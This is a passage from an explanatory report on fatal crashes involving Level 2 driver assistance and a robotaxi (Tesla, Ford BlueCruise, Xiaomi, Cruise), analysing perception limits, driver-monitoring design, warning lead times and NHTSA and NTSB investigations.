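The camera software therefore had to identify the object as a vehicle. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had detected the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. NHTSA closed its inquiry into the Williston crash in January 2017 without finding a defect. It noted that carmakers had designed the emergency braking of that period for rear-end collisions, not for vehicles crossing the road.

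A developer can make the software brake more readily, but it will then brake more often when the road is clear. Suppose a car passes 100,000 signs, bridges and barriers in a year. If its software misclassifies one in 10,000 of them as a stopped car, it will brake hard without cause ten times a year, perhaps with another car close behind.

Ford dealt with this problem by accepting that its system would miss some stationary vehicles. According to the NTSB, Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle at speeds above 65 mph (105 km/h) if the sensors have never registered that vehicle as moving. Automatic emergency braking can still activate at those speeds, but only if the combined camera and radar data reach the highest of six confidence levels. Ford told investigators that it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that level for a stationary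 vehicle in conditions like those of the two Ford crashes. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph rule.

Outside tests had not covered these conditions either. When Ford built the cars, American test programmes checked emergency braking against a stopped vehicle at up to 25 mph, and the European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) at up to about 50 mph. The Ford performed well in those tests. From September 2029, a US rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h) and at least start braking at up to about 90 mph, including at night. Drivers are expected to supervise because the car will miss some objects, but regulators can require it to miss fewer.

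A maker can also remove a hazard by restricting the operational design domain, the conditions in which a system can be used. Lorries cross a highway only at junctions, so limiting a system to roads without junctions removes that hazard. Tesla relied on drivers to follow its instructions about suitable roads, whereas Ford's software allows hands-free driving only on selected motorways with ramps instead of junctions. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked six carmakers to build in limits of this kind. In July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a lorry turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. The crash was fatal, and NHTSA reviewed it in its investigation of Autopilot. Ford's restriction is incomplete, because drivers can still use BlueCruise on most marked roads if they keep their hands on the wheel.

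### San Antonio and Philadelphia

In both Ford crashes, a 2022 Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling faster than 65 mph at night towards a stationary car. The NTSB's findings, published on 31 March 2026, describe the camera and radar output but not how Ford's suppliers built the recognition software, so a learned component is again likely but unconfirmed.

On 24 February 2024, at 9:48 p.m., a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio. Its driver's blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, but the NTSB could not establish why he had stopped. A Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph (120 km/h), killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver, who was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." The Ford had neither braked nor requested emergency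 braking, and the module that should have stored its camera and radar detections recorded nothing.

The car in the Philadelphia crash, eight days later, left a better record. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of Interstate 95, in a work zone with a speed limit of 45 mph, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, the Ford, travelling at 72.4 mph (117 km/h), hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. Both of the other drivers died. One had been standing beside the cars and the other was getting out.

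The Ford's record of the last two seconds shows how little its perception system contributed:

| Seconds before impact | Vehicle ahead in the combined camera and radar data | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 | A moving vehicle 71 metres ahead and to the right | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 | None | None |
| 0.4 | A stationary vehicle 15 metres ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 | None |
| 0.2 to 0 | The same vehicle, confidence 0 out of 5 | Requests a collision warning |

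The moving vehicle was probably a car that had just swerved around the Elantra. The NTSB thinks the detection at 0.4 seconds came from the radar, because the camera system never reported a threat. But a low-resolution image from the same camera, taken one second before impact, shows a car in the lane and what appears to be a person beside it.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the Ford driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which stemmed from overreliance on the automation. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the road. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond because she was impaired by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distracted, probably by her phone. The NTSB attributed her distraction to overreliance on the system and misuse of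 it. It estimated her blood alcohol at between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL, against a Pennsylvania standard of 0.08. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's decision to let drivers use BlueCruise without the function that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and Newsday reported that the case was still pending when the NTSB met.

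### Whether an attentive driver would have had time

In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, which the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a sudden hazard. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

At the speed of the San Antonio car, a driver who takes 2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 147 metres to stop. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 396 metres, or 12 seconds. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid it shortly before. An attentive driver would therefore have had ample time to stop, even with an extra moment to realise that the Honda was standing still.

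The margin in Philadelphia was much smaller. At 71 mph, the same driver would have needed about 135 metres to stop, and a curve and a crest limited the view to about 160 metres. The car that swerved away may have hidden the Elantra for part of that distance. At the posted limit of 45 mph, the driver would have needed about 69 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver keeping to the limit would probably have had time to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it.

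NHTSA examined the same question on a far larger scale in its Autopilot investigation, EA22002. The agency reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use (*Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could measure how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least 10 seconds in 19 crashes, 5 to 10 seconds in 40, 2 to 5 seconds in 42 and less than 2 seconds in 8.

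The agency could also establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents, and in 82 per cent of these the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These figures support the premise that drivers usually have time to act, but they also show that many did not use it. They don't measure how often supervision works, because the agency reviewed only crashes, not the occasions when a driver noticed a stopped car and braked in time.

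Drivers could not rely on the car to hand back control in time, either. According to NHTSA's 2022 summary of 16 collisions at roadworks and emergency scenes, quoted in TweakTown's *Damning report claims Tesla shuts off Autopilot right before a crash*, Autopilot released control less than one second before impact on average. That is shorter than either reaction time in the simulator study, so the hand-over came too late. The headline may lead readers to suspect Tesla of trying to avoid blame, which the figure does not show.

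### Why instructions do not keep drivers attentive

Carmakers reply that they tell drivers they remain responsible. Tesla has long maintained that Autopilot is not self-driving and requires a fully attentive driver, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Ford tells Mach-E owners in the manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." After the NTSB's meeting, Ford pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to the Oregon television station KTVZ. A spokesperson also called alcohol a key factor, ArcaMax reported.

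Ford's statement about equipment failures is correct in a narrow sense. The cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed because Ford had designed it that way, and under SAE's definition of Level 2 the driver was responsible for seeing them. Alcohol is a weaker explanation, because police in San Antonio found no signs of intoxication in the Ford's driver, although the man he hit was impaired.

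The safety argument depends on how drivers actually behave, but the makers' reply establishes only what they are supposed to do. The NTSB cites research dating back to the early 1990s that documents automation complacency in several industries. Part of the difficulty is that people miss hazards more often when they are rare. In one laboratory study the NTSB describes, half of the road scenes contained a hazard, and viewers could usually spot it within half a second. In another, only 1 per cent of the scenes contained a hazard, and viewers given a similarly brief look missed it 57 per cent of the time. A driver on an empty motorway at night is in a situation much closer to the second study.

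Studies on real roads have also found that drivers do more unrelated things with Level 2 systems switched on than when they drive themselves, and look away from the road for longer. One study found that this was considerably worse with a later version of one maker's system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an earlier version. Better automation can therefore weaken the supervision meant to catch its remaining errors. Another study found that some drivers crashed even though they had seen the hazard, because they expected the car to deal with it.

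Explaining the systems' limits to drivers more fully would probably not solve the problem. The NTSB found that lack of familiarity was not a factor in any of the Level 2 crashes it had investigated. The San Antonio driver had covered nearly 12,000 miles in his car and understood the system's limits. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, surveyed owners and found that 12 to 52 per cent, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. Design and marketing may account for some of that difference.

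An IIHS comparison of BMW and Nissan models from 2013 to 2019 found that cars with Level 2 systems did not have lower crash rates than similar cars with only collision warnings, emergency braking and other crash-avoidance features. This is evidence against a safety benefit, at least for cars of that age, but neither it nor the evidence above proves that Level 2 systems cause more crashes than they prevent.

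### What the driver monitoring measured

A carmaker that cannot rely on instructions to keep drivers attentive has to detect inattention. The Teslas that crashed at Williston, Mountain View and Delray Beach used force on the steering wheel as a measure of attention. Carrier Management (2022) reported NHTSA's finding that most of the drivers in the crashes then under review had satisfied the monitor by complying with Tesla's alerts.

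Ford monitors the driver more directly, using a camera on the steering column to track the head and eyes. Software assigns the driver's gaze to a zone such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell. It classes the driver as distracted after more than 5 continuous seconds of looking away from the road, but a look back of only 0.2 seconds resets the timer. In principle, a driver could alternate indefinitely between looking away for 4.8 seconds and glancing back for 0.2 seconds, keeping their eyes off the road 96 per cent of the time without triggering an alert.

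The San Antonio driver came close to doing this. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system rated him attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least 5 seconds, but neither alert restored his attention for long. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That range includes the whole of a glance that began before the 30 seconds, so the true figure could be as low as 10.

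The Philadelphia case exposed a different weakness. The monitor recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen for the last 5 seconds and rated her attentive with high confidence. One image from its camera shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably her phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another driver in the same position in the same model and had him look at a phone held there. The system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. Its camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot show what is between the wheel and the windscreen. Ford had also not designed the system to detect drowsiness or intoxication.

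Judging from the data, the eye tracking worked in both crashes. The software correctly registered the San Antonio driver's brief looks at the road, and the Philadelphia driver was facing forwards. The problem was a failure of validation, in the terms used earlier. Engineers could have verified that the monitor met its specification and still have missed the problem, because the specification defined attention by the direction of the driver's gaze, and a fifth of a second was enough to count.

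Euro NCAP's requirements for its top safety ratings are an example of a stricter specification. They come from an October 2025 protocol, so they did not apply to the 2022 cars.

| Property | Ford Mach-E, 2022 | Euro NCAP, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest look away before an alert | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
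| Phone held at the steering wheel | Not detected | Detection required in specified positions |

Under these rules, the San Antonio driver's quick glances at the road would not have reset the timer. It is less certain that he would have avoided the crash, because the recorders do not show where he was looking throughout the three seconds after his last alert. Two seconds of watching the road in that time would have reset even the stricter timer.

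The right limit also depends on the car's speed and how far ahead the driver can see. Suppose a stopped car comes into view just as the driver looks away, and the driver starts to react only when the alert sounds. On the Philadelphia curve, where the view is 160 metres, a car travelling at 45 mph covers 60 metres during a 3-second look and needs another 69 to stop. With a 5-second look, the total rises to 170 metres, and the car hits the stopped one. At 71 mph, even a 3-second limit is too long, because the car needs about 231 metres in total. Testing the monitor alone would not reveal this, so engineers have to verify it together with the car's speed, the road and the driver's reaction time. BlueCruise did not tighten its alerts or lower its top speed in work zones.

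The NTSB asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop performance standards for driver monitoring. Six years later the United States still had none, although NHTSA was continuing its research. At the March 2026 meeting, board member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", as Shepardson reported. The NTSB now wants NHTSA to require monitors that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it, and repeat alerts quickly enough to keep lapses in attention short. The NTSB also asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

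### The Autopilot recall and whether it worked

In June 2022, NHTSA opened EA22002, an investigation of Autopilot in an estimated 830,000 Teslas. The opening notice, *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), describes the problem as crashes into emergency workers and their vehicles at the roadside. By the time NHTSA closed the case in April 2024, it had widened the investigation to about 2 million cars and redefined the problem. The closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes it as controls that may not prevent crashes caused by a lack of driver engagement.

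NHTSA compared Autopilot with other makers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an outlier for combining weak monitoring with few restrictions on use. Autopilot also resisted small steering corrections and switched Autosteer off when the driver persisted, whereas the other systems the agency tested paused and then resumed. This discouraged drivers from helping to steer and could confuse them about which functions were on. In 55 of the 446 crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, the driver appeared to have unknowingly cancelled Autosteer while the cruise control kept the car moving. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control.

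On 12 December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla filed a recall of all 2,031,220 cars in the United States with any version of Autopilot. The company conceded that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was an over-the-air software update. According to the Tesla news site Teslarati, it included extra checks on drivers who used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways or near traffic controls, and suspended those who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. Because the defect Tesla had declared was in driver supervision, the update did not have to make the car better at detecting lorries or stopped vehicles.

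On the day it closed EA22002, NHTSA opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and allowed drivers to reverse it easily. When the agency tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered, it could not find any difference between when warnings began before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). This result matters because a driver can cover the camera deliberately, but it does not show how the update performs when the camera has a clear view. The 20 crashes are also hard to interpret without knowing how far the updated cars had driven.

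Tesla had installed the update in 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8 per cent of the total, by the time of NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), submitted in January. That figure doesn't show whether drivers now watch the road. As of October 2026, NHTSA is not known to have published a conclusion to the query. NHTSA is separately investigating BlueCruise, and upgraded that investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025, according to Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). The agency is examining the system's limits and drivers' ability to respond when it reaches them.

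## Warnings that come too late: Tesla in poor visibility and Xiaomi at roadworks

Ford's and Tesla's driver monitors check whether the driver is paying attention. A car also needs a runtime monitor for its own perception, to warn the driver when the cameras no longer capture the road properly. Such a monitor can fail to warn of a problem (a missed alarm) or warn when nothing is wrong (a false alarm).

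As with emergency braking, engineers usually have to trade false alarms against late warnings. Suppose a monitor checks the camera image ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour, and wrongly flags one clear image in 10,000. The driver gets three or four false alarms an hour and soon stops taking them seriously. Engineers could remove most of these by having the monitor warn only after the image has been poor for two seconds, but a car travelling at 29 metres per second (104 km/h) covers 58 metres in that time.

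A useful monitor therefore has to meet a third requirement, enough lead time between the warning and the moment the car would hit something if it continued at the same speed. A monitor that detects every case of glare but warns only half a second before impact leaves the driver too little time to avoid the crash.

### How much warning a driver needs

If a driver takes time t to react to a warning and then brakes from speed v at deceleration b, the car travels vt + v²/(2b) before it stops. Dividing by v gives the minimum lead time for the warning, t + v/(2b). The table applies this to a few cases, including the 2-second reaction time that the simulator study found in drivers who had just looked away from the road.

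| Case | Speed | Reaction time | Braking | Distance needed | Lead time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive driver on a motorway | 29 m/s | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 104 m | 3.6 s |
| Driver who had looked away | 29 m/s | 2 s | 7 m/s² | 118 m | 4.1 s |
| Attentive driver, slippery road | 29 m/s | 1.5 s | 3.5 m/s² | 164 m | 5.6 s |
| Attentive driver at lower speed | 20 m/s | 1.5 s | 7 m/s² | 59 m | 2.9 s |

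A car is going too fast once it can no longer stop within the distance visible ahead. If fog cuts that distance to 60 metres, the attentive driver in the table should drive no faster than about 20 metres per second (73 km/h). A monitor that measured visibility well could warn a faster car while the road ahead was still empty, much earlier than a system that must first detect an obstacle.

### Tesla's switch to cameras alone

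Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) extends Autopilot's functions to city streets and junctions. Despite the name, it is Level 2 driver assistance, and Tesla now sells it as "FSD (Supervised)". According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It also developed a degradation detection system, which is meant to recognise when the cameras' view is degraded and alert the driver. Tesla installed this system in new and existing cars through a software update.

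Elon Musk has argued that removing radar makes cars safer, because a car with two kinds of sensor has to choose which to rely on when they disagree. This is a real design problem, as the conflict between Uber's system and Volvo's radar and brakes showed. But disagreement between sensors is also evidence that one has failed. A car with only cameras lacks that evidence, so its software has to recognise poor visibility from the affected images.

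### The death of Johna Story

Shortly after 5 p.m. on 27 November 2023, two vehicles collided on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, and blocked the left lane. According to the state police account in CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed*, a Toyota 4Runner stopped and two people got out to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y then hit the Toyota and one of the two, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene. (NHTSA dates the crash to 28 November, probably because it was already past midnight in Coordinated Universal Time.)

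The woman was Johna Story. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes her death as the first known pedestrian fatality linked to Tesla's automation, and says blinding sun had also caused the earlier collision. The Tesla was using FSD, and Carscoops reported that the car's video shows direct sunlight obscuring the road ahead. As at Mountain View and Delray Beach, the crash is confirmed to have involved a learned component, though the component's exact output before the crash is not public.

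Police brought no charges because the sun had been in the driver's eyes. The blog post *NHTSA's investigation into Tesla "full self-driving" has link to Arizona* objects that a person or automated system that cannot see must slow down. This objection can be turned into a usable specification that the car must always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

The police explanation also shows a flaw in relying on the driver. Low sun may blind the driver as well as the cameras, which engineers call a common-cause failure. A warning alone may achieve little in that case, so the car may also have to slow down by itself.

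Radar might have helped, because sunlight doesn't affect it and it works well in fog and dust. But car radars often filtered out stationary vehicles, as the Autopilot crashes showed.

### Nine crashes and a change of focus

NHTSA opened investigation PE24031 in October 2024. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes, including Story's, that happened after a car using FSD entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. At that point NHTSA described the problem broadly, as a failure of the system's engineering controls to react appropriately to poor visibility.

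By the time NHTSA closed this first stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one reported injury. It had also narrowed the problem to the degradation detection system. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, with missed or late alerts. In each of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

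The agency's wording covers both crashes with no warning and crashes where the warning came too late. The agency has not published how many seconds passed between alert and impact in each crash, so outsiders cannot compare the warnings with the 3.6 seconds calculated above. They also cannot work out how often the monitor succeeds, because the agency again reviewed only crashes. The crash count may also be too low because of gaps in Tesla's data.

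Tesla began developing an improved version of the monitor on 28 June 2024, seven months after Story's death and one day after it submitted a report on the crash to NHTSA. The company later estimated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed in the cars. That could mean anything from preventing a crash to sounding an alert slightly sooner.

NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 cars, up from about 2.4 million at the earlier stage. The agency was concerned about the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", and added six more recent incidents for analysis. It still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

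### What NHTSA wants to know

In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent on 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for almost exactly the data an engineer would need to judge a monitor. Tesla must give the numbers of correct, false and missed detections for two versions, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and say how many examples of fog, glare and dust it used to train and test them. These questions suggest that the monitors are themselves learned components and, like the perception software they check, have no line-by-line specification.

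To establish how much warning drivers get, NHTSA asks how long FSD takes to recognise that its view is obscured, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches itself off. The agency also asks how far ahead the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. With those distances and the car's speed, anyone could calculate whether a driver had enough room to stop.

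In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" message from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow message is less annoying if it appears often, but a driver who is looking elsewhere is more likely to miss it or notice it late. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on safety. It has also asked about changes since April 2023 meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they made the system miss more real hazards.

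Other questions concern what Tesla tells its customers. The letter quotes a post by Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", replying to someone who said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. It also quotes a company post claiming that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. Such statements make it hard to establish an operational design domain, because a driver who believes them has no reason to take over when fog appears.

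The letter requests records about an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public, and it could as easily be a proposal that Tesla's engineers examined and rejected as a warning that they ignored.

Tesla had until 12 August to reply. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight answers, including those on the design of the alerts, the nine crashes and the trade-off between false braking and missed hazards. The investigation was still open in October 2026, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) discussed it alongside a new crash into a police car in Fairfield, California. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was on or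 that poor visibility played any part in that crash.

Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* notes that an engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall. But NHTSA has not yet found a safety defect. If it meets its usual 18-month target, it will finish the analysis by September 2027, though the first stage took 17 months instead of the target of eight.

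Tesla's public response has been mainly technical. At an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" method that it said eliminated the effects of glare. Musk said the method bypasses the processing that normally turns the sensor's readings into a picture. Raw readings can preserve contrast that this processing loses, but they can't restore detail where sunlight has saturated the sensor or fog has blocked the view. According to Transport Topics, executives said in April 2026 that Tesla had changed the cameras on older cars to address the problem and was still working with NHTSA. Story's daughter had sued Tesla and the driver, and the case has since been settled on undisclosed terms.

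### Why a network's confidence is a weak warning signal

Tesla might have avoided a separate monitor by warning the driver whenever its perception network's confidence scores dropped, but this would work only if the scores dropped in glare.

An object detector assigns confidence scores only to the boxes it draws. If glare completely hides a stopped car, the detector draws no box, so there is no low score to trigger a warning, and the output is the same as for an empty road.

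Even when a network produces a confidence score, the score only compares the classes the network was built to recognise. A typical classifier calculates a number z for each class and converts these numbers into shares that add up to one. The share for class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^z over all classes. If the numbers are 6 for "empty road", 2 for "vehicle" and 1 for "pedestrian", the network's confidence in "empty road" is 98 per cent. This means only that "empty road" scored far higher than the two alternatives. Unless the developers add a class for images in which nothing can be recognised, all the confidence is divided among the existing classes.

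A network's confidence is a useful but unreliable sign of whether its output is wrong. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2017) found that networks tended to be less confident when they made mistakes or received unfamiliar inputs. But *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proved that a common type of network can be almost completely certain about inputs that look nothing like its training data.

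This happens because these networks consist of many linear pieces. An input that moves far enough from the training data in a fixed direction ends up staying within a single piece, where each z changes linearly. The gap between the highest score and the others then almost always keeps growing, and the top share approaches 100 per cent. Camera pixels have a limited range, so glare can't move the input infinitely far from the training data. The proof still shows that such a network's confidence need not fall as the input becomes stranger.

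Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticised the whole approach in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They point out that a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs, and may be uncertain about an ordinary animal that resembles both. Uncertainty about the label therefore doesn't reliably show whether the input is unfamiliar. They raise a similar objection to methods that compare the network's internal features with those of its training images, because the network learned those features for another purpose.

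The usual way of scoring these methods is also a poor guide to how well they would work in a car. Researchers often set the threshold so that the method accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. At that setting it rejects one familiar image in 20, so a car checking ten images a second would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Smoothing these out would again reduce lead time.

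Glare, fog and dust are easier to deal with than unfamiliar inputs because developers know about them in advance. They can collect labelled examples, measure contrast directly, or check whether lane markings are still visible at the expected distance. An independent sensor can also help. Tesla's possible failure is therefore less excusable than a failure to recognise something nobody had thought of.

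### The Xiaomi crash at Tongling

At roadworks, a warning can come too late even when the view is clear. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway near Tongling, in Anhui province, China, and caught fire. The three people in the car, all university students, died. Xiaomi, an electronics company that had started selling cars a year earlier, published a log of the car's data on 1 April. The car had been using Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 feature that follows a planned route on motorways.

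According to the company, barriers closed the car's side of the road for repairs and diverted traffic to the opposite carriageway. The main entries in its log are as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | The feature is switched on; the car is travelling at 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | The car warns the driver about mild distraction |
| 22:36:48 | The car warns the driver to hold the steering wheel |
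| 22:44:24 | The car warns of an obstacle ahead and starts to slow down |
| 22:44:25 | The driver takes over, steers left and presses the brake pedal 31 per cent of the way |
| 22:44:26 | Speed is 105 km/h; the brake pedal is at 38 per cent |
| 22:44:26 to 22:44:28 | The car hits the barrier; the last confirmed speed is about 97 km/h |

The impact therefore came roughly 2 to 4 seconds after the warning. The log records times only to the second, so a more precise estimate is impossible. The attentive driver in the earlier calculation needs 122 metres to stop from 116 km/h, or 3.8 seconds of warning at that speed. The car slowed from 116 to about 97 km/h before the impact, so it covered roughly 60 to 120 metres after the warning. Even at the top of that range, an attentive driver would have had barely enough room to stop, and in the middle of it, far too little.

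The driver probably reacted within about a second. He or she did not brake fully, but a person who suddenly has to take over at night must first identify the obstacle and decide whether to brake or steer around it. The two earlier alerts may indicate inattention during the trip, but the last came more than seven minutes before the crash, so they do not show what the driver was doing in the final seconds.

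Braking hard without waiting for the driver would have helped more. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of the warning, the car could have stopped in 74 metres. It would have stopped well short of the barrier if the barrier was 120 metres away, and hit it at about 50 km/h instead of 97 if it was only 60 metres away.

But Xiaomi said that the automatic emergency braking in this version of the car, which has no lidar, responded to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers, and not to obstacles such as traffic cones, water-filled barriers, stones or animals. Roadworks on an expressway consist largely of obstacles that the system did not respond to. The emergency braking may have met its specification, while the route-following feature allowed the car to approach such obstacles at 116 km/h. Xiaomi has advertised neural networks as part of its driving software, so the car very likely used a learned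 component, but the company's published account does not identify what any network detected.

No official report explaining the crash is known to be public. It is still unclear when the sensors first registered the barriers, whether the roadworks had adequate signs and lighting, what started the fire, and whether the people inside could have opened the doors. The log comes from the manufacturer and contains only selected entries. If those entries are accurate, the warning was short, but they cannot show whether that was because of the range of the cameras, an unfamiliar arrangement of barriers or a high threshold for raising the alarm.

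Chinese regulators acted without waiting for a public explanation. In April 2025, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology summoned carmakers and told them to test driver assistance thoroughly, state its limits clearly and stop exaggerating its abilities in advertisements. It also objected to carmakers trying out unfinished software on customers. In September 2025, the ministry published a draft mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems. The proposed standard would take effect in 2027 and require driver monitoring and tests on both tracks and public roads.

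Xiaomi recalled 116,887 standard SU7s in the same month. China's market regulator said in the recall notice that the cars' motorway assistance might not adequately recognise, warn about or handle certain extreme situations, which could increase the risk of a collision if the driver did not intervene in time. The remedy was an over-the-air software update. In the notice, the regulator did not attribute the Tongling deaths to this defect.

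## Behaviour after a collision: the Cruise dragging in San Francisco

Tesla's and Xiaomi's systems could hand control to the driver in an emergency, however late. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so its software must also decide what to do after a crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), then hit her too. The robotaxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

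Most of the evidence comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. Exponent, an engineering consultancy, analysed the car's data, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told regulators. Cruise released both reports in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger transport in the state (Cruise, 2024). Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and Stanford CIS (2024) notes that Exponent is known for working with defendants and that much of its report is blacked out. Both reports still contain findings that embarrassed Cruise.

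The case is a confirmed one, because Exponent states that Cruise's software predicted the paths of other road users with a deep-learning model.

### Pulling over or staying put

A self-driving car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) defines as a "low-risk operating condition". In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out that, despite the word "minimal", SAE's definition does not require the risk to be as low as possible.

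Neither definition determines where the car should stop. A car that stays in a traffic lane risks a second collision. In the two Ford crashes at San Antonio and Philadelphia, three people died in or beside cars stopped on a motorway. In a city, a stationary robotaxi can also hold up an ambulance. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) reports that by the summer of 2023, San Francisco's emergency services had made dozens of complaints about robotaxis that blocked roads or disrupted their work. Pulling over avoids these dangers, but the car has to move to do it and may drag someone trapped underneath.

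Whether the car should pull over therefore depends on the probability its software assigns to someone being trapped. If driving over a trapped person does 1,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for a few minutes, pulling over is better only when that probability is below one in 1,000. It may be that low after the car scrapes a parked van, but probably not after the car hits something it cannot identify.

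After a collision, a self-driving car can wait for a human to look at the scene. Cruise's remote staff in Arizona could see and hear what the car recorded, and they connected within about five seconds of the impact, but the robotaxi was already moving again by then.

### From the first impact to the final stop

The robotaxi, a converted Chevrolet Bolt with nobody on board, was waiting at a red light at Market Street, with a Nissan in the lane to its left. Both cars set off when the light turned green. On the far side of the junction, a woman walked into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, apparently because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

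The table follows Exponent's timeline and adds two early speeds that Koopman read from its graphs. Times are relative to the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

| Seconds | Robotaxi's speed (km/h) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | – | The software detects the pedestrian and labels her correctly |
| −7.9 | 9 | She enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 22 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.8 | – | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
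| −2.9 | 28 | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h |
| −2.0 | 28 | The software loses its continuous track of her |
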